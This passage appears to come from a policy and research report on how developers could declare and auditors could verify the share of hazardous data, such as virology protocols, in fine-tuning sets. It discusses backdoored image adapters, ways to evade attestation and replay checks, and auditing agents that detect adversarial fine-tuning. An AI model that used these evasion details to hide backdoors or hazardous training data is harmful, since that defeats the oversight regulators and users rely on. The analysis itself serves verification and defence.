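Another California law, SB 53, does deal with catastrophic harm. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The firm's adapter and its base model together took less than 1% of that computation to train. SB 53 requires the largest developers it covers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. It concerns what a model could help someone do, and doesn't require developers to describe the training data. The legal research organisation LawAI notes that if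 courts accepted xAI's arguments, those arguments would also call into question parts of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

The AI Act separately requires training data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care and criminal justice, to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Such data-quality rules would not expose a correct protocol for making a virus more transmissible, because it contains no errors. European privacy law requires organisations to tell people how they will use their personal data, but virology questions usually contain none.

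The laws that require developers to describe their training data don't require them to address danger. One law does, but it covers only the largest models and doesn't require a description of the data.

### What developers publish

The first summaries under AB 2013 were mostly vague. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as a short document that lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These categories identify only the data's source, so a hazardous protocol could belong to any of them. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data.

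Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure that scores major AI companies on what they disclose, shows a similar pattern. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief in the xAI case, quotes the December 2025 edition as finding that companies were least open about the inputs to their models, such as training data and computing power. They also differed most from one another in this area. The index covers large developers, so we can learn little from it about the thousands of people who upload adapters.

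Those people usually describe their work on a model card, the page that accompanies a model on a hosting site. On Hugging Face, a card can list the base model, the licence and the datasets, but the uploader can leave the dataset field empty. Files can also contain a record of how someone trained them. Africa and colleagues collected both kinds of information for the 63,288 image adapters in their survey:

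| How the uploader trained the adapter | Share of adapters | What the file records |
|---|---|---|
| With the first of two popular programs | 21% | Optimiser, learning rate, information about the image dataset, and how often captions and trigger words appeared |
| With the second program | 45% | Base model, number of training steps and one trigger word |
| With other or unidentified software | About a third | Varies |

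How much uploaders disclosed depended mostly on which program they had used, and few of them probably made a deliberate choice. But the researchers could identify the base model family for 98.1% of the adapters, perhaps because nobody can use an adapter without knowing which model it fits.

Even the detailed records have limited value for detecting misuse. Africa and colleagues searched 13,224 of them for signs of a backdoor. About 12% of the adapters used a rare trigger word, but this is also a common, innocent way to name a new subject. Only 22 combined one with regularisation, which keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. The researchers conclude that backdoors visible in these records are rare. But an uploader can edit or delete the record before publishing the file, and people hiding a backdoor have the most reason to do so, so the count is a poor guide to how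 many hidden backdoors exist.

Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of text adapters. If their documentation also depends on the training software, an investigator will often have to guess the learning rate and dataset size, which many property inference methods assume are known.

### Three ways disclosure rules can fail

Some critics think rules like AB 2013 would fall short even if every developer complied. Shen and colleagues argue that such rules often require the wrong information, that nobody enforces them properly, and that publishing the information changes little.

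They call the mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements the specification gap. To measure it, they rank types of disclosure by how much access each gives to the data, then work out the least access that each aim requires. The lowest level is a written description of the data, followed by answers about whether a particular record was included, a sample of records, and the whole dataset. Checking whether a dataset is representative, for example, requires a large random sample or the full set, but AB 2013 requires only descriptions.

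Hazardous content isn't one of the aims they analyse, but the same reasoning applies, because the proportion of hazardous data is also a fact about the data's make-up. An inspector who read 59 random records from the virology firm would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hazardous answers. Even a long written summary could omit them.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues argue that nutrition labelling, which advocates often compare to AI transparency, has worked badly. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Training data is probably harder to check than vitamin content, because governments employ few AI experts and the required disclosures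 are too general to test against a model.

Developers also have a reason to say as little as possible. An honest summary can provide evidence for a copyright or privacy lawsuit that would cost far more than the penalty for a vague summary. The incentive is stronger for hazardous data. A developer who declared training on abuse images would be confessing to a crime, and one who declared training on dangerous virology could expect hosting sites to remove the model.

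Finally, disclosure may fail to improve companies' behaviour, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Disclosure is supposed to work by letting customers choose better products, but customers may not understand the information or may have no better product to choose. American home buyers face up to 50 disclosure forms, which haven't stopped predatory lending. Companies can also adapt in unhelpful ways. After the US required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because makers faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. A law that punished only undeclared dual-use data could similarly lead developers to put warnings on every biology model, which people would then ignore.

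These examples are good evidence that disclosure rules can fail, but weaker evidence that such rules are useless. The vitamin tests don't show how accurate the labels would have been without a rule. The criticism also applies less to the EU, which has a standard form, a responsible agency and large fines. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Europe's enforcement is stronger, but doubt that the required information will be useful enough.

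### The case for publishing summaries anyway

The defenders of AB 2013 in the xAI case were answering the company, but some of their arguments also apply to these critics. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They say that businesses need it to judge whether a model could expose them to legal claims, and that parents care whether developers trained their children's chatbots on datasets known to contain abuse images. In a separate brief, reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers argue that undisclosed training data can hide illegal material.

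The case for AB 2013 as a protection against abuse images has some merit, even though none of the law's 12 topics mentions them, because developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets. Researchers have found abuse images in several well-known public datasets. If a developer names one of these, a journalist or child-protection body can recognize the link to abuse images even if the developer doesn't mention it. Shen and colleagues also think disclosures should be aimed at such specialists rather than ordinary consumers.

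This works only if the developer names a dataset that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI's broad categories would give a journalist nothing to look up, and the virology firm's collection is private. Even a vague summary has an advantage over silence, though, because a firm that states in writing that it used only textbook material has made a claim that someone might later prove false, perhaps with a leaked file or a former employee's testimony.

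Making the summaries more specific would address much of the criticism, but it would also make the law harder to defend in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defends AB 2013 partly by arguing that it requires so little. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. LawAI notes that companies can claim trade secrecy more easily for specific details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions. A hazardous proportion is more specific than anything AB 2013 now requires. But if the virology firm had to publish its 5% figure, a competitor would learn very little about how to copy its dataset, so the trade-secret objection seems fairly weak.

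## What to disclose about hazardous data, and how it could be checked

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 makes developers state what share of their fine-tuning data was hazardous. Research on property inference suggests an argument for requiring it:

1. A released model reveals part of what its fine-tuning set contained, so keeping the dataset private doesn't keep its composition secret.
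2. Outsiders can infer the composition only roughly, so inference can't replace a statement from the developer.
3. Developers should therefore declare the composition, and outsiders should use inference to test what they declare.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise holds only in some cases. Estimates from the medical chatbots were fairly accurate after training on the full text, but often no better than guessing after training on the answers only. Nobody has published a measurement for hazardous text. A developer who keeps a virology dataset private may well be keeping its composition private too.

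Leakage alone also isn't a reason to disclose. If a hospital's chatbot reveals how many of its patients have HIV, the hospital should fix the chatbot rather than publish the figure. The argument for disclosure also needs the premise that outsiders' claim to the information outweighs the owner's interest in keeping it secret. This is plausible for hazardous data, because the people a misused model could hurt had no say in how the developer trained it. Leakage mainly weakens the developer's reply that the figure for hazardous data is a valuable secret, since a rival with the weights might already be able to estimate it.

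The evidence that inference is too rough to replace disclosure is much stronger. Even in favourable tests, estimates are often off by one or two percentage points, so a fine-tuning set that is 3% hazardous could be mistaken for one that is 1% or 5%. An estimate also doesn't show where the hazardous records came from or whether the developer used them to teach refusals.

Testing a declared figure should be easier than estimating an unknown one, because the verifier has a specific claim to check and a cooperative developer can supply the weights and training settings that an outsider would have to guess. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, using shadow models to train a classifier that predicts from a model's first layer whether the declared proportion is right.

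Duddu and colleagues set the test so that 5% of false declarations would pass. On census records, every honest developer who declared 0% women passed. The pass rate fell to 49% for those who honestly declared 10% and 13% for those who honestly declared 50%, even though for these figures the test accepted anything within ten points. On X-rays of hands, between 39% and 99% of honest developers passed, depending on the proportion. They conclude that inference can't be used on its own.

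The perfect result at 0%, while it looks encouraging for hazardous data, doesn't show that a test could tell 3% from none, because the nearest alternative in that experiment was 10%. The developer can also cheat by slightly altering the first layer's weights. Duddu and colleagues did this and made every falsely declared model pass at several of the X-ray proportions. Training the classifier on altered models as well cut the pass rate on X-rays to 25% or less.

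A rough calculation suggests that such a test could check declarations but would mostly catch large understatements. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, an accuracy nobody has achieved for hazardous text. To challenge only 5% of honest developers, the verifier should challenge a declaration only when the estimate is at least 3.3 points above the declared figure. A developer who declared 0% when the truth was 3% would then be caught 44% of the time, and one who declared 3% when the truth was 10% would be caught 97% of the time.

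### Four options for one company

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open language model to assist vaccine laboratories and releases the adapter. Its fine-tuning set has 50,000 question-and-answer records. In 1,500 of them (3%), the answer would materially help someone make a virus more dangerous, although the company may lawfully hold them all. It could disclose this in four ways:

| | Publish the data | Publish categories and proportions | Report confidentially to a regulator or auditor | Disclose nothing |
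|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | Every record | That about 3% of answers are hazardous, and in what broad way | That a report exists, and any conclusion the regulator publishes | Whatever they can infer from the adapter |
| Who could misuse it | Anyone who downloads the data | Someone looking for a dangerous adapter | Someone who leaks or steals the report | Nobody, beyond those who misuse the adapter itself |
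| What a competitor gains | The whole dataset | A rough idea of the mix | Nothing, unless the report leaks | Nothing |
| What a weight-based test could contradict | The claim that these records produced the adapter | The 3% figure, if the truth is much higher | The same figure, with better knowledge of the training settings | Nothing, because the company has claimed nothing |

Publishing the data would allow by far the best check, because anyone could relabel the records under a different rule, or train an adapter on them and compare it with the released one. But it would also give anyone 1,500 hazardous answers. The company could publish only the other 48,500 records, but then nobody could check what it had held back.

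Publishing the proportion of hazardous records is much less dangerous than publishing the records, though someone seeking a harmful model could search a hosting site for the highest figures. Broad bands, such as "1% to 5%", would make that search less useful. Exact figures would also overstate the accuracy of the labelling, since reviewers often disagree about which records are hazardous. A competitor would learn that the company found such records worth including, but would still have to find or write them.

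A confidential report can contain much more. An auditor who read 99 random records would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the hazardous ones, and could ask why the company needed them. The main risk is that a regulator collecting such datasets from many companies would hold a dangerous archive. The trusted research environment described by Bloomfield and colleagues avoids this. Approved users send their code to the data, and only checked results leave. English health researchers already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to analyse patient records. An auditor could run a labelling program on the vaccine company's servers in the same way and take away only the counts.

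If the company discloses nothing, it avoids the work of labelling and can't be caught in a false statement. A hosting site that flagged the adapter would have only its own rough estimate, and couldn't tell an honest company from a careless one.

This company would probably do best to publish the category and a band, and to give an auditor the exact figure and access to the records in confidence. This would warn users to be careful with the adapter without giving them the hazardous answers. It wouldn't work for material that is illegal to hold, which a developer should report to the authorities.

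### Objections to disclosure

Biosecurity researchers have the clearest reason to oppose publishing the data. Bloomfield and colleagues say governments should be wary of restricting access to biological data, but they argue that open access is the wrong default for a narrow set of newly created data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. Their argument is a strong objection to publishing the 1,500 records but a weak one to publishing how many there are. They add that releasing a model's weights would be less worrying if the data needed to fine-tune it for harm were hard to get.

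Another objection is that a penalty for having hazardous data would discourage defensive work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Lawmakers could avoid this by penalising false declarations instead of the presence of lawful data, and by counting requests and replies separately. They could also set different duties for different kinds of material. Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar approach to model access, in which models would refuse the most dangerous questions from everyone, answer an intermediate group for verified researchers, and answer the rest for anyone.

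If developers faced no penalty for having trained on hazardous data, they would have less reason to lie about it, but some would still lie to keep their models on hosting sites. Shen and colleagues warn that developers can respond to disclosure rules by relabelling, reprocessing or cherry-picking datasets instead of using less sensitive data. A fine makes lying unprofitable only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If a false declaration is worth $100,000 to the vaccine company and a test catches 5% of such lies, the fine must be more than $2 million. If the test catches 44%, a fine of about $230,000 is enough. California's fine of $2,500 per violation is far below both amounts and would deter almost nobody.

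Some honest developers would also fail this test, so a failure should lead to a closer audit, not directly to a fine. Duddu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. A developer who fails the inference test, which takes little compute, can ask for an exact cryptographic check. Or the verifier can make the inference test lenient and run the exact check on a random selection of those who pass.

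A common worry about disclosure rules is that they will burden small developers. Shen and colleagues warn against overburdening small companies without changing what large ones do. They also report that groups opposing AB 2013 wanted its standards to apply only to high-risk AI. If developers had to disclose what proportion of their data is hazardous, most of the work would be human review. An automated grader with the error rates from the earlier example (a 91% catch rate and 2% false alarms) would flag 2,335 of the vaccine company's records, which would take about 78 hours to review at two minutes each. Someone with 2,000 recipes would have about 40 false flags and finish in 80 minutes. The burden would fall mostly on developers whose data is hazardous, which seems fair. The grader would still miss 135 of the vaccine company's hazardous records, so even an honest company would declare 2.7%,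 and the rules would have to allow for errors of that size.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Duddu and colleagues point out that legal or commercial reasons may prevent a developer from showing its training data to a verifier. The data may include patients' records, for example. Inferring what the data contained from the model avoids this problem, but it works only if the model leaks information about its training data. A hospital that trained its chatbot to hide its patients' characteristics would then look like a developer evading the test. A confidential check of the data itself would let developers protect privacy in the model without arousing suspicion.

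### Proof-of-Training-Data

An auditor who receives a dataset also needs to know that it is the one the model was trained on. The vaccine company could hand over its 48,500 harmless records and leave out the rest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem, along with giving outsiders access to datasets while preserving privacy.

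In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The procedure should nearly always pass honest developers and fail those who report different data. They don't prove that their own method meets this standard, but it makes cheating harder.

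The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then checks it in three ways.

**Memorisation.** A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the average loss is 3.0 and the loss on d is 2.6, M is 0.4. Across a group of records, M should be highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on them. If it isn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the records.

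The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the weights won't match exactly, but a large gap shows that the training transcript is wrong.

**Data order.** The developer calculates a random seed from the whole dataset using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short, unpredictable fingerprint. The seed determines the order of the records. Changing one character of one record would completely change the order, so the developer can't easily construct a false dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

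Running the memorisation and data-order checks on 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, Choi and colleagues could detect transcripts that joined two separate training runs or contained invented checkpoints. They could also detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the records it claimed to have used in one stretch of training.

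A developer hiding hazardous data instead trains on records it doesn't report. The memorisation check can't detect this because the verifier doesn't have the hidden records to test. Retraining can detect it, and did when 5% computer code was added to a stretch of ordinary web text. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, because retraining every stretch is impractical.

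That limit matters less for fine-tuning. At ChatDoctor's training speed, three passes through the vaccine company's 50,000 records would take about nine GPU-hours, or $27 at $3 an hour, so an auditor could repeat the whole run. It is less clear whether the comparison would reveal 1,500 missing records on the same subject as the others. Choi and colleagues tested only a 50% addition when the extra text came from the same source as the reported data.

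The developer also has to cooperate from the start by fixing the seed and saving checkpoints. A hosting site couldn't use this method on an adapter uploaded anonymously last year, and would have to infer from the adapter itself whether it was trained on hazardous data.

### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address unreported data by recording every update. Their software stores fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimiser's state in a signed chain, then replays a random selection of updates to check that the reported data produced the reported change. On a two-billion-parameter model, this took at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training.

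With 1% of updates replayed, the method almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that other researchers had found were enough to poison a model. By comparison, Liu and Sharma found that the 2023 memorisation test couldn't reliably detect added data.

A 1% replay rate may be too low for a short fine-tuning run. Suppose the vaccine company trains on batches of 64 records and packs its 1,500 hazardous records into 24 batches. Over three passes, those batches would produce 72 updates. If replay were the only way to catch the company, it would go undetected with probability 0.99⁷², or 48%. Replaying 5% of updates would reduce this to 2.5%. Spreading the hazardous records over more batches would make the company easier to catch.

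The verifier can also ask whether a text was in the training data, but needs a copy of the text. The chain therefore can't show how many records were hazardous unless someone labels the data. The chain is also secure only if the developer can't tamper with part of the recording software. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models they trained from scratch, so its performance on adapters is unknown.

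### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which applies this to training data. The developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the dataset and weights without revealing them, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on the committed data. For the vaccine company, the calculation could count the hazardous records and return 1,500 without showing the auditor any of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proofs to a committed dataset and to quotas for different kinds of data, which could enforce a limit on the proportion of hazardous data.

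These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one training step of an adapter for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, an hour of training would take about six weeks to prove on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a much faster proof, which took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model in the figures Xia and colleagues collected. But it proves only how well a model performs on text the auditor chooses, and doesn't identify the training data.

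Computing on secret data without a zero-knowledge proof also takes substantial resources. Duddu and colleagues had the developer split every number into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two independent servers, which trained the model together without either seeing the data. Counting the records required few resources, but training even these small models took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes. Trusted hardware, which runs programs in a sealed part of a chip, is much faster, but Xia and colleagues note that the verifier then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

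A proof can't be more accurate than the labelling rule it applies. A panel of three reviewers can't run inside a cryptographic calculation, so the rule would have to be an automated grader with known errors. Shen and colleagues add that cryptographic methods depend on exact matches. If a developer changed one word of a known hazardous document, its fingerprint would be completely different, so a proof that the original was absent wouldn't rule out the altered copy.

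### Auditors with the model and the dataset

Someone still has to judge what the records would teach a model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an AI agent. The agent could read the fine-tuning set, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It then scored the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight models fine-tuned for harmful purposes with data that passed ordinary content filters, and on five harmless fine-tuned models.

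With all its tools, the agent caught 56% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. An agent that could only question the models had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while one that could only read the data scored 0.85. Reading the data often helped the agent decide which questions to ask. When only 1% of a dataset was harmful, an agent that read a few records usually missed the harmful ones, but having other AI models summarise the entire dataset helped it find them.

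The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of the same five harmless models. Some harmless models also received high scores because fine-tuning had slightly weakened their refusals. Those scores may be a fair warning, but they aren't evidence of hazardous data. Egler and colleagues asked the agent to judge whether a model was dangerous, not to estimate a proportion.

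For the vaccine company, an auditor could combine these checks at modest cost. The auditor could repeat the training run to test whether the company had handed over the right dataset, and use an AI agent to look for records that the automated grader missed. Most of the cost would come from the 78 or more hours that experts spent reading flagged records and deciding which were hazardous.
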